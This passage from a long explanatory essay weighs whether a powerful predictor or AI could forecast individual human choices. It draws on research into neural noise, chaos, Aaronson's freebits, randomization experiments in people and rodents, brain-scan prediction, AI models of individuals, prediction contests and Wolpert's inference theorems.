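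Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, used a computer model of 31,346 rat neurons to follow such disturbances further. A major source of noise is the connections between neurons, which often fail to pass on a spike. Nolte and colleagues saved the model's complete state, then ran it twice from that point with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs. With the noise switched off, one extra spike in one neuron made the voltages diverge almost as far in the end. But when the model gave each neuron a fixed recording of its inputs, so that no change could spread, an extra spike caused only a small, brief disturbance.

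In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to trigger extra spikes in one neuron at a time in awake mice while recording a few hundred of its neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the neighbours were firing more and fewer than 1 per cent were firing less. A program using the other neurons' activity picked out the stimulated neuron from up to ten candidates about 60 per cent of the time. The effect soon faded, and doubling the number of extra spikes increased the response by only about a fifth.

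The mice were resting, so this experiment couldn't show whether an extra spike ever changed what a mouse did. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which bursts of spikes in deeper layers of the brain affected behaviour. A burst is a much larger disturbance than the failure of one connection, let alone the movement of one atom.

### Averaging, habits and near ties

Noise at the scale of atoms can change someone's behaviour only if something amplifies it at every scale in between. AI Impacts points out that if a single scale had no chaos, the disturbances below it would average out. Engineers design computers to have such a scale. A stored bit is either 0 or 1, and the jostling of individual electrons almost never flips it, so the same program with the same input gives the same output. AI Impacts thinks brains have no scale that is always free of chaos.

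But there is good evidence that brains average out some of their noise. If 10,000 neurons each carry the same signal with independent noise, the noise in their average is only a hundredth as large as in one neuron. London and colleagues concluded from their extra spikes that the brain probably uses the rate at which neurons fire rather than the exact timing of each spike, which noise would disrupt. In the model of Nolte and colleagues, the voltages soon diverged, but most neurons' firing rates varied far less than they would have if each spike came at random. But averaging doesn't remove noise that many neurons share, and neurons can come to share noise when one spike causes 28 others.

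Spike timing can also stay precise, at least when the outside world is driving the neurons. In Nolte's model, signals from the senses briefly overcame the chaos and produced spikes that were reliable to within a millisecond. Similarly, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) found in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* that when living mice touched an object with their whiskers, the number of spikes in the recorded neurons often varied as little as is theoretically possible.

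The remaining noise is more likely to change a choice when the options are close. In a simple model, the brain compares two options, one ahead of the other by some margin, and noise with a bell-curve distribution shifts the comparison one way or the other. Even a predictor that knows the margin exactly can do no better than predict the option that is ahead.

| Margin, as a multiple of the typical noise (its standard deviation) | How often the favourite wins |
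|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 4 | 99.997% |

Lloyd's half plate of chile rellenos belongs near the bottom of this table. His neurons never fired in exactly the same pattern on two visits to Josie's, but he ordered the same lunch and his wife knew he would. A choice between two dishes that the diner likes equally belongs at the top. Noise then determines the choice as a coin toss would, although the diner didn't decide to choose at random and may sincerely give a reason afterwards.

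A near tie between two options can still have large consequences. Suppose a woman can hardly decide which of two parties to attend, and she meets her future husband at the one she picks. A predictor might foresee nearly everything else she does that week and still be wrong about where she will live in ten years. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly predicts people's dinners, films and socks but is "regularly blindsided by the most interesting, consequential, life-altering decisions". Important decisions are not always close, and many people marry without hesitation, but an earlier near tie can determine which important decisions a person faces.

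AI Impacts doubts that simulating someone's neurons would help predict that person more than a second or so ahead. Beyond a certain horizon, a detailed weather simulation is less accurate than the historical average for the date, and a rule of thumb about a person might similarly beat a simulation of their brain. This is a fair objection to relying on a single simulation. But weather forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how often it rains. With a good enough model of a brain, a predictor with enormous computing power could do the same to estimate the probability of each choice. AI Impacts warns that this would also fail in some chaotic systems, because the probabilities themselves change unpredictably. It is unknown whether human choices are like that.

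### Odds that nobody can know

A predictor that can't tell whether someone will choose tea may still give the correct probability, such as 54 per cent. Aaronson asks whether people might be unpredictable in a stronger sense, so that nobody could know even the odds. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Almost everyone would agree that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index has a probability of one half of being even three weeks from now. People disagree about the probability that humans will make contact with aliens in the next 500 years, and a careful forecaster might offer a range, such as 10 to 30 per cent, and refuse to narrow it.

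Some theorists think a forecaster who can't give a definite probability just hasn't finished the analysis, because anyone's willingness to bet reveals one. Aaronson answers that a rational person may decline both sides of a bet. Even if everyone has a definite probability, people who start from different assumptions can reach different probabilities without anyone making a mistake.

Most uncertainty of this kind comes from ordinary ignorance, which a better predictor could remedy. It can remain despite every future technology only if physics prevents anyone from learning some fact. Aaronson proposes the quantum state of the universe at the Big Bang, since no known law fixes that state or gives odds for it. He supposes that some particles still carry undisturbed pieces of that state, which he calls *freebits*. Since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, a predictor couldn't read a freebit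 in advance without disturbing it.

A freebit could affect a decision through a chain like this. A photon reaches the brain, where an electron absorbs it. This slightly shifts a few molecules beside one of the channels that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and a nearly tied decision goes one way instead of the other.

Aaronson sets demanding conditions for this to work. The photon must not come from anything a predictor could have measured beforehand. This rules out laser light, because a predictor could examine the laser and calculate the odds for its photons. The chain from photon to decision must also be fairly quick, with ten seconds acceptable but not a year. And the photon must leave no other large traces, or the predictor could observe those instead of the brain. Radiation left over from the early universe might meet some of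 these conditions, but it dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and it would not reach people deep in a mine.

He doesn't think the same argument makes the weather unpredictable in the stronger sense. Suppose a supercomputer, using the best measurements quantum mechanics allows, calculates a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding a butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the probability, which already averages over countless disturbances of that size. In a brain, though, a single neuron on the verge of firing might change the odds.

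The experiments on extra spikes make the later part of the chain more plausible, since a disturbance in one neuron does spread to others within a fraction of a second. They don't support the distinctive part of Aaronson's idea, which is the role of freebits. The noise in Nolte's model has fixed odds, which the researchers matched to laboratory measurements, and it accounts for rapid divergence without any freebits. Aaronson says he is sceptical of the idea himself and claims only that it is coherent and testable. The idea would be false if people were as predictable as comets, or if every quantum state that affects a decision came from something a predictor could have measured.

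The objection Aaronson considers most serious involves an AI program that converses as well as a person and breaks ties by consulting motion sensors in a gerbil's box. If nobody can know the odds of the gerbil's movements, nobody can know the odds of the AI's choices either, as long as the box is connected. Yet it seems absurd that a gerbil could make the AI free. He replies that in a brain, unlike in this machine, the source of the noise may be impossible to separate from the thinking. The objection has little force for someone who cares only about prediction, because the gerbil would make the AI harder to predict.

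At matching pennies, freebits would give an avoider no advantage over a hidden fair coin, since neither side can guarantee better than an even chance of winning. Freebits would matter more for probability forecasts. Foster and Vohra's randomizing forecaster could still stay calibrated about people who hadn't seen the day's forecast, but it couldn't give the correct odds for any single choice.

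## Experiments that set people and animals against predictors

Noise in the brain may sometimes decide what a person does, but people can't use it at will. When they try to choose at random, most fall into patterns that a very simple program can exploit. The key-press program in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* predicted the next key correctly about 70 per cent of the time just by counting which key had followed the same few presses before.

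Aaronson says in his book *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* that he couldn't beat the program, even though he knew exactly how it worked. He had the method and all the data, but he would have had to keep the tallies in his head and look them up before each press. A program that uses the last four presses needs 32 tallies, which a computer can track easily but a person typing quickly would struggle to. So a predictor may need only a small advantage in computing to stop an unaided person from recomputing its predictions. One student, who said he "just used his free will", did hold the program to 50 per cent, the same rate expected if he had chosen keys by flipping a coin.

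Some of the patterns come from how people react to winning and losing. *Cannabis use is associated with sexually dimorphic changes in executive control* describes a touchscreen version of matching pennies in which people choose a blue circle or a yellow square while a computer tries to predict their choice. The computer can easily predict players who repeat a choice that just won or drop one that just lost, so players have to learn to suppress both habits.

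### Learning to be random

In *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (2004), the psychologist Allen Neuringer reviewed some sixty years of studies in which people tried to produce random sequences, for example by calling out heads and tails. In almost every study, statistical tests could easily distinguish their sequences from random ones. But with one exception, the researchers had told people to be random without telling them how well they were doing.

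The exception was an experiment that Neuringer published in 1986. Students typed 1s and 0s on a keyboard over many sessions. They got no feedback on their first 6,000 digits and did as badly as everyone else. Neuringer then showed them how their digits scored on one statistical test. Once they could pass it, he added another, until there were ten. The tests measured things like the share of 0s and how often the students switched digits. By the end, the students passed all ten and some other tests that Neuringer tried.

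People can therefore learn to remove patterns that somebody points out to them. But Neuringer's students never faced a predictor, and one might have used the patterns that still made them fail some tests.

Pigeons can learn to vary their behaviour too. Page and Neuringer rewarded pigeons for making eight pecks across two keys in a sequence that differed from each of their previous 50, and the pecking became close to random. When the birds got food just as often without having to vary, they went back to easy sequences such as eight pecks on the left key.

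An earlier experimenter, Schwartz, had failed to teach pigeons to vary their pecking and concluded that rewards make behaviour repetitive. But he also required exactly four pecks on each of the two keys. Eight tosses of a fair coin give four heads and four tails only 27 per cent of the time, so a bird that pecked at random would seldom have earned food.

Even Page and Neuringer's rule didn't require randomness. A pigeon with a good enough memory could have earned every reward by cycling through a fixed list of 51 sequences, and a predictor that discovered the list would have been right every time. Testing whether animals can avoid prediction therefore requires an opponent that looks for such patterns.

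### Rats against three computers

Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, tested rats against three computer opponents. A rat chose the left or right port and could get a reward only if the computer had failed to predict its choice from its record in that session. The weakest opponent checked what the rat had usually done after the same recent choices and rewards, and reacted only to a strong preference. The middle one used the same method but also reacted to slight preferences. The strongest used *boosting*, a machine-learning method that combines many weak clues into one prediction. Each opponent played against 12 or 13 rats.

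Tervo and colleagues also ran the stronger programs on the records of rats that had faced a weaker one, to see what the weaker one had missed. The table shows the computer's rate of correct predictions, calculated from the rats' reward rates. Chance is 50 per cent in every row.

| Opponent the rats had faced | Program predicting their choices | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Weakest | 58% |
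| Weakest | Middle | 66% |
| Weakest | Strongest | 69% |
| Middle | Middle | 57% |
| Middle | Strongest | 65% |

Rats that had faced only the weakest opponent were about as predictable to the strongest opponent as Aaronson's typists were to his program. Rats that played against the strongest opponent removed more of their patterns. They won about as often in their first session as the other rats did in theirs.

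With practice, some rats beat the weakest opponent up to 60 per cent of the time, which is more often than they could reliably have won by choosing at random. Tervo and colleagues conclude that these rats had learned something about how the computer made its predictions and used this to do the opposite of what it predicted. Scriven's avoider does the same, though the rats wanted a reward and presumably weren't trying to prove the computer wrong.

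Against the strongest opponent, the rats seem to have stopped trying to outguess the computer and started choosing at random. To test this, Tervo and colleagues changed the game without warning. The computer now rewarded every instance of one hidden pattern, such as left-left-right, and occasionally also rewarded unpredictable choices. Choosing at random would earn a reward on about 16 per cent of trials, while repeating the pattern perfectly would earn one on 33 per cent.

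Eight rats that had previously faced the middle opponent were getting 24 per cent by the third session, as much as rats with more than 15 sessions of training. Sixteen rats that had faced the strongest opponent got only 14.5 per cent, no better than random choice. In the first session they had produced the rewarded pattern about as often as the others, but the rewards didn't change what they did next.

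Tervo and colleagues tested whether these rats were still trying to outguess the computer and missed the simple hidden pattern because they were considering too many possible patterns. They simulated learners that did this, remembering up to six choices. None of them both did as well as the rats against the strongest opponent and did as badly as the rats on the hidden pattern.

A further test used a drug to switch off the rats' anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps an animal build a model of how its surroundings work. Four rats playing the middle opponent became less predictable, and their wins rose from 44.5 to 47.6 per cent. Trying to work out the opponent had apparently made their choices easier to predict. The drug made no difference in six rats playing the strongest opponent, as one would expect if they had already stopped using that region to choose.

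The rats could still learn. Tervo and colleagues suppressed the supply of noradrenaline, a signalling chemical, to the same region in five rats that had faced the strongest opponent. These rats then found the hidden pattern and reached 22 per cent.

In this random mode the rats won about 48 per cent of the time against the strongest opponent, slightly but reliably less than the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. Tervo and colleagues can't tell whether this shortfall comes from a small bias in a random process or from an imperfect pseudorandom one, and they note that no experiment can prove a process is truly random. A better program might have predicted the rats more often.

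Mice respond to this kind of opponent in much the same way. In *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, Aloor, Sit and colleagues (2026) trained mice against an opponent that exploited patterns in their choices and rewards. As they learned, the mice moved from predictable strategies to a nearly random one, and the same analysis showed that monkeys playing the same game also used that strategy. The mice's brains still responded strongly to each reward, but these responses no longer predicted the next choice.

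An animal that ignores its rewards can miss easy gains, as the rats missed the hidden pattern. Belkaid and colleagues gave mice a task in which learning a sequence would have earned the most rewards. The mice chose almost at random instead, which still succeeded often. Once they had learned to do this, they didn't notice when the timing of the rewards changed.

*Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* found that players in a game between a fox and a rabbit chose more randomly after a loss. Those who did this most had the least success, against both simulated and real opponents. The paper still calls random choice a "safe default" against a strong opponent.

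### Reading a choice from the brain

The predictors so far used only a record of past choices and rewards. A brain scanner supplies data that the person being predicted doesn't have. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Volunteers in the scanner watched a stream of letters that changed twice a second. They pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, on average about 20 seconds into each trial. They then reported which letter was on the screen when they decided.

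Seven seconds before people reported deciding which button to press, a program could predict their choice from activity near the front of the brain. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Blood oxygen responds slowly to brain activity, so the activity itself may have come up to ten seconds before the decision. A later review, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, puts the accuracy at 55 to 60 per cent.

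Soon and colleagues asked their volunteers to relax and not to follow any pattern, but didn't ask them to beat a predictor. They tested 36 people, scanned 14 who pressed both buttons about equally often without being told to, and analysed the results from 12.

Aaronson asks whether such predictions are better than his grandmother could make. He suggests comparing the scanner with a program given only the earlier button presses. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) reports figures close to this comparison. A program using only the previous press and any slight preference for one button could predict the next press 62 to 64 per cent of the time. This is about as accurate as the scanner, and a person could make the same predictions with pencil and paper.

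The same paper describes the volunteers' choices as close to random, because each press carried about 0.95 bits of new information and a fair coin toss carries 1. Choices this close to random by that measure can still be predicted much better than chance. A biased coin that lands heads 63 per cent of the time also carries 0.95 bits per toss, and anyone who always bets on heads will be right that often.

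Lages and colleagues had suggested that the scanner was picking up only traces of the previous press, which happened to help predict the next one. The 2014 paper argues that, if so, the scans should reveal the previous press even better than the next. They didn't reveal it at all, so the signal probably is related to the coming choice.

Even so, the scan adds little for a predictor that already has the record of presses. Suppose that predictions from the scan are right 60 per cent of the time, predictions from the previous press are right 63 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the predictor should use the one from the previous press, so it is still right only 63 per cent of the time overall. The scan does help to show which predictions are more reliable, because the two agree on about half the trials, and on those they are right 72 per cent of the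 time.

Predictions from electrodes inside the skull have been more accurate, though they were made much closer to the action. In 2012 Uri Maoz and colleagues reported an experiment in which epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, played matching pennies for money. After a five-second countdown the patients raised one hand, and they won if it wasn't the hand their opponent raised. Half a second before the signal to move, a computer predicted in real time which hand two of the patients would raise, with 68 per cent accuracy. An improved system, tested on recordings from seven patients, was right 83 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent when it could skip the 30 per cent of trials on which it was least confident.

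Unlike Soon's volunteers, these patients had a reason to be unpredictable. But many of them had probably chosen a hand before the countdown ended. If so, the computer was detecting a decision they had already made, which is easier than forecasting one.

### Cancelling a movement

People may still have time to defy a prediction made half a second ahead. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this with a game that *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes. The game relied on the *readiness potential*, a slow change in voltage over the brain's motor areas that usually begins about a second before a spontaneous movement. After a green light came on, players waited about two seconds and then pressed a pedal whenever they liked, earning points if they pressed it before the light turned red.

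At first the computer turned the light red at random times. It then learned from the recordings what each player's brain activity looked like before a movement, and began turning the light red when it detected that activity. In the last stage, the players knew what the computer was doing and tried to move unpredictably.

The red light leaks the computer's prediction that the player is about to move. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, players could still defy the prediction by cancelling this simple movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began, but not if it changed later. This deadline varies from one movement to the next, and it may be impossible to tell in a particular case whether it has passed.

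A player might do better still by hiding the readiness potential from the computer. *Suppress Me if You Can* (Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can learn to do this, using 22 participants, 19 of whom were included in the analysis. Each person first made 100 pedal presses so that a program could learn their brain signals. They then made 300 more, and after each one saw a score for the size of the readiness potential before it. An average signal scored 50, and they had to find a mental strategy that lowered the score. The researchers found no evidence that anyone could lower it.

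An avoider may have other ways to escape such a detector, because the participants had to move spontaneously and without doing anything abnormal, such as moving very slowly. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues mention earlier work in which the readiness potential almost disappeared when people made deliberate choices between options they cared about. The detector also predicts only that someone is about to move, so in matching pennies it would show that the avoider was about to pick a number, but not whether it would be 0 or 1.

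### AI models of individual people

Language models can predict individual choices without any data from the brain. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published one called Centaur in 2025. They further trained Llama, Meta's language model, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur takes a description of an experiment and one participant's choices so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

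When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices it hadn't seen in training, it beat psychologists' specialized models in nearly every experiment. It typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the option a person chose, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialized models. These figures can't be compared with a single chance level, because the number of options varied between experiments.

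Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. Researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur kept giving the original task's correct answers. If instructions affect its answers so little, telling it that a participant is trying to be unpredictable might hardly change its forecasts.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues described simulated copies of 1,052 Americans, built from two-hour interviews. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions in that person's place. The copies matched the real people's answers to 69 per cent of the questions in a standard social survey. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81 per cent of their own answers, so the copies were about 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves at matching the original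 answers.

A group at Columbia University got much weaker results in 2025 with copies built from people's answers to about 500 questions. Across 19 studies, the correlation between a person's new answers and the copy's averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

The people in these AI studies had little reason to resist prediction. They were answering surveys or doing psychology experiments, and nobody showed them a forecast they could defy. So we can't infer from these studies how well the same models would predict someone trying to avoid being predicted.

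The predictors in these experiments also didn't vastly outcompute a person in the sense that the standard reply requires. Training Centaur took far more arithmetic than anyone could do by hand, but the model doesn't work through a particular person's decision step by step, as a complete simulation of their brain would. It uses regularities in people's past choices, as Aaronson's tally does on a much smaller scale.

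People's failures against weak predictors are better evidence of how they would do against a far more powerful one than their successes are. If a tally of key presses can predict someone 70 per cent of the time, a far more powerful machine with the same record would do at least as well. But the student who held the tally to 50 per cent might still have lost to a better program. The rats' weakest opponent, for example, predicted 58 per cent of the choices they made against it, while the strongest could predict 69 per cent of those same choices.

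## Whether chance and chaos are the only limits left

A stronger program can find more patterns in the same record, as the strongest of the rats' opponents did. Even if a person can't recompute its predictions and nobody leaks them, noise in the brain, deliberate randomizing and chaos can still make it fail. Even in a world without chance or chaos, it could fail because it lacks data, runs out of time, or faces another machine as powerful as itself.

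### What the predictor hasn't observed

Missing information can also limit a predictor. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to leave work by the left-hand door on Friday, and tells nobody. She didn't choose at random, and she is sure to stick to her plan. But a predictor that hasn't scanned her brain can only work out which decisions fit the facts it has. If half the people who fit those facts would go left, it will put the probability at 50 per cent, however fast it is.

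A secret seed is harder to protect than the note because every pick the avoider makes with the seed reveals a little about it, while the note reveals nothing until Friday.

A coin that has landed behind a screen defeats the predictor for the same reason the note does. It is already heads or tails, but the predictor can't see which. So randomizing often helps an avoider by creating a fact that the predictor hasn't observed. A quantum coin may be different, because there may be no fact to observe until the avoider measures it.

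*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) traces prediction errors to four sources: poor measurement of the outcome, missing or inaccurate data about the person, a faulty model, and true randomness. Extra computing power helps mainly with the model. Yan and Rahal argue that an outcome can be called unpredictable only from certain data. The remaining error might be due to chance or to something nobody has measured yet.

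A Dutch contest shows how much the right data can matter. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which people in the Netherlands would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset came from government registers covering about 6 million people. The other came from a survey with only 1,382 usable cases, but it included whether and when people intended to have a child.

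| Data | Future parents the best model found | Its predictions of a child that came true | F1 score | Highest F1 score that chance allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 64% | 55% | 0.59 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Survey | 66% | 91% | 0.76 | 0.86–0.94 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages and would be 1 for a perfect forecast. For the last column, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception could cause errors.

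The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey group, which makes a high score easier to get. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model still did no better than the survey model. Asking people what they planned helped more than adding millions of records. A simple model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64 on the survey. On the registers, a fine-tuned language model scored 0.57, slightly less than a standard method, and training on more than about 100,000 people added very little.

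Even the best model scored well below the maximum that chance allows, so chance in reproduction can't explain all its errors. The rest could come from missing data, imperfect models, or chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner. An avoider could also make such predictions worse by lying about their intentions or refusing to answer.

Trying more models on the same data can achieve very little. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 facts about them and their families at fifteen. They trained up to 15,160 models for each fact. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, the median score was 0.03. A model that used one piece of information usually did almost as well. The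 children's height at fifteen was among the easiest facts to predict, but a model that used only sex and height at nine nearly matched the best of the thousands.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard software, and a far better predictor might find patterns that it missed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar point about an earlier contest that used the same study. The contest's low scores show that people can't predict much from the data they typically have, but not that lives are unpredictable by nature.

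Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) to find out what the predictions had missed. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. Charles attended an online school. He usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but that term he had moved to the basement and often played video games. When his mother found out, she made him come back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

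The data on Charles ended when he was nine, so no model could have accounted for his later move to the basement. That doesn't make the move fundamentally random. A predictor that had kept collecting data on him would have recorded the move and could have lowered its forecast, but by then it would have been forecasting the next few weeks instead of the next six years.

Missing data is therefore a separate limit. A predictor can often reduce it by observing more, but waiting for the data leaves less time to calculate.

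### Finishing before the person acts

Suppose a machine simulates a person k times as fast as they live, and they will make a choice at time t. If the simulation starts at time 0, it reaches the choice at time t/k, so the predictor gets

t − t/k

of notice. For a choice an hour away, a simulation at twice normal speed gives 30 minutes' notice, and one at ten times normal speed gives 54. A simulation at half normal speed finishes an hour after the choice.

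A physicist who read *The Unexpected Clanging* argued that no machine could simulate every particle in a person even at normal speed. People are mostly warm water, and heat constantly passes through them as infrared light. A machine whose parts are larger than the molecules they represent must send signals further than the body does. If each part were ten times as wide as a water molecule, light would take ten times as long to travel between neighbouring parts, and the simulation would run at a tenth of normal speed. The only exception the physicist could imagine was a computer in the crust of a neutron star, which would be so far away that its messages would take years to arrive.

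This is a good argument against simulating everything, but a predictor may not need to. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, about three million times slower than light. If only nerve signals mattered, a machine 450 kilometres wide could pass messages between its parts as quickly as a brain 15 centimetres wide does.

The physicist accepts that a predictor could use a simpler model if a good one exists. Engineers design digital computers so that simple rules describe them reliably, but nobody designed people that way. AI Impacts explains that if a single neuron behaves chaotically, a model with only a few variables for each neuron may not be good enough, in which case the predictor has to model proteins instead. If a protein amplifies still smaller disturbances, the predictor may need a quantum calculation of the protein's atoms.

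A predictor needs to simulate particles only if something amplifies their behaviour, and then chaos is usually the bigger problem. If the simulation stops matching the person after about a second, even an infinitely fast machine can't predict them more than about a second ahead. Where the brain averages out its noise, a much simpler model may be enough, like the one Lloyd's wife used to predict what he would have for lunch.

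Speed can also limit a predictor, even without chaos. Suppose an avoider waits for the evening news bulletin, runs its text through a hash function, and keeps feeding each result back in for ten minutes. They then pick 0 if the final number is even and 1 if it is odd. Once the bulletin is out, the pick is fully determined, and the predictor may know the whole procedure. But each step needs the result of the one before, so unless someone finds a shortcut, a million computers like the avoider's will finish no sooner than one. A predictor with far more total computing power may therefore fail unless it also has a faster processor.

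### When the person has a machine too

The reply that a person can't recompute the prediction holds only if they work alone. Someone with 100 units of computing power loses to a predictor with a million, but could win by borrowing a machine with slightly more than a million, repeating the predictor's calculation and doing something else. In matching pennies, this would raise their success rate to 100 per cent, from the 50 per cent guaranteed by flipping a coin the predictor can't see.

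Besides speed, the helper needs the predictor's method and data, and a rival company with an equally large computer might have neither. The person must also follow the helper's advice, so the predictor has to predict the person and the helper together. If the predictor is still far more powerful than both, the standard reply applies again.

Two equally powerful machines can't both be perfect predictors, even without chance or chaos. David Wolpert proved this in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* and gives a simpler version in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). He describes a predictor by its setup, which includes the question it is asked, and its yes-or-no answer. A predictor can *infer* a fact about the world if, for each value the fact could take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the fact have this value?"

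The theorem is that two predictors can't both infer each other's answers if people can set them up independently, meaning that no setting of one rules out any setting of the other. In Wolpert's example, someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes and, at the same moment, asks Alice whether Bob will answer no, so they can't both answer correctly.

| Bob answers | Alice answers | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
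| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

Bob is right when the answers match and Alice is right when they differ, so they are playing matching pennies. Exactly one of them is right each time, so if Bob is right 99 times in 100, Alice is right once.

The proof holds no matter how fast the predictors are or how much information they have. Wolpert points out that it holds even if someone gives a computer the correct answer in advance, because the computer's output can make that answer wrong. This is diagonalization again, and the logical limit that computing power was supposed to remove returns when a second machine is powerful enough.

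But the theorem doesn't help a person who faces a single powerful predictor. One machine can infer another as long as the other can't infer it, and a group of independent machines can include one that infers all the rest. The theorem also allows two machines to be reliable about most things, so Bob and Alice could both be excellent at predicting burglars. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) notes that such limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions, not to every possible question.

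### Crowds and the person who decides

Individual unpredictability often cancels out in a group. Demographers forecast how many children a country's people will have by extending past trends, although even the best register model in the Dutch contest missed 36 per cent of the people who had a child. Cantrell and colleagues found a similar effect in measures that combined several answers about one family, such as a material hardship score that averages eleven questions about things like hunger, eviction and unpaid bills. The median accuracy was 0.06 for combined measures and 0.02 for the others, as one would expect if random errors in single answers partly cancel.

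This helps little when the result depends on one person. Suppose a council has nine members, and four are certain to vote for a plan and four against it. The ninth is so undecided that even the best predictor can be right about that vote only 54 per cent of the time. On average, the predictor will correctly predict about 95 per cent of the votes, but only 54 per cent of the council's decisions.

People who copy one another can make a crowd unpredictable in the same way. If ten thousand people all do whatever one leader does, predicting them is as hard as predicting the leader.

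Neither case adds a new limit. Noise, randomizing, chaos or missing data make the leader and the ninth councillor hard to predict, and the group makes the consequences larger. AI Impacts compares this to chaos by asking whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history, and notes that historians disagree. If so, a nearly tied decision in one person's brain might sometimes affect millions of people.

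### Control in place of prediction

A predictor may be able to prevent harm without knowing what anyone will do. One reader of AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that people forecast the weather but also find ways to cope with whatever weather comes. A roof, for example, keeps out rain that nobody predicted. Another reader suggested asking an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

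A bolder reply is that chaos makes a system easier to control, because a tiny push can have a large effect. *The Structure of Opacity*, a personal essay, makes the related point that one simplified description of a system may let you predict its average behaviour and another may let you control it, even if no description gives its exact future.

According to AI Impacts, a controller steering a chaotic system must be able to apply the kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies, and must correct the path before the error grows too large, which means acting faster than the Lyapunov time. Suppose an object's distance from its intended path starts at one millimetre and doubles every second. A controller that corrects it every three seconds keeps it within 8 millimetres of that path. If the controller loses contact for twenty seconds, the error grows to about a kilometre.

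This condition may be impossible to meet for a brain. If the brain amplifies disturbances up from single atoms, the controller would need to make atom-sized corrections inside it more than once a second. But if some level between atoms and the whole brain averages out the noise, the important disturbances come from outside. The controller might then be able to steer the person by controlling their surroundings, unless those are chaotic too.

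Other people can also interfere with a predictor's attempts at control. One commenter argued that someone can cancel a much more intelligent outsider's small pushes on a system by watching and correcting it more often than the outsider does. The person correcting the system can make this easier by basing some decisions on random numbers that the outsider can't influence. The commenter also thought that if steering a person takes constant correction, a trip into the countryside might free them.

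These limits apply to controlling someone completely, but preventing harm usually takes much less control. A locked door stops a burglar without changing the burglar's brain. Persuasion doesn't need complete control either, because a manipulator only has to make the wanted choice more likely and can try again if the first attempt fails. AI Impacts suggests unpredictable people would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, but one reader objected that ordinary people already manipulate one another very successfully.

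Wolpert's theorems apply to control as well, and rule out a device that could infallibly bring about any result someone asked for. As with prediction, this doesn't rule out a device that is very good at one job.

### Whether the argument from chaos proves too much

People have planned trips to the moon and lived through winters in Antarctica, even though chaotic systems are common and nobody can predict them for long. Critics cite these examples against the argument that chaos prevents any AI from planning much better than people do. According to that argument, planning requires prediction, so chaos stops anyone from planning far ahead. Critics reply that nothing in this reasoning is specific to AI, so if it worked, it would show that people can't plan either.

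The objection works against that general argument but not against narrower claims, such as that nobody can foresee a pinball's path after a dozen bounces. Such limits apply to people and machines alike, but both can still make good plans that don't depend on the pinball's path. AI Impacts itself says there is still plenty of room for an AI to outperform people at many tasks.

Showing that an AI could plan no better than people would require showing that people have already found almost all the regularities in the world that are useful for planning. That is hard to believe while scientists keep finding more. A reader of AI Impacts imagined an AI that did the work of ten trillion unusually capable people, each thinking at a hundred times normal speed. This AI would be far more powerful than humanity is now, but it still couldn't predict how a hidden quantum coin will land.

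### One miss in many attempts

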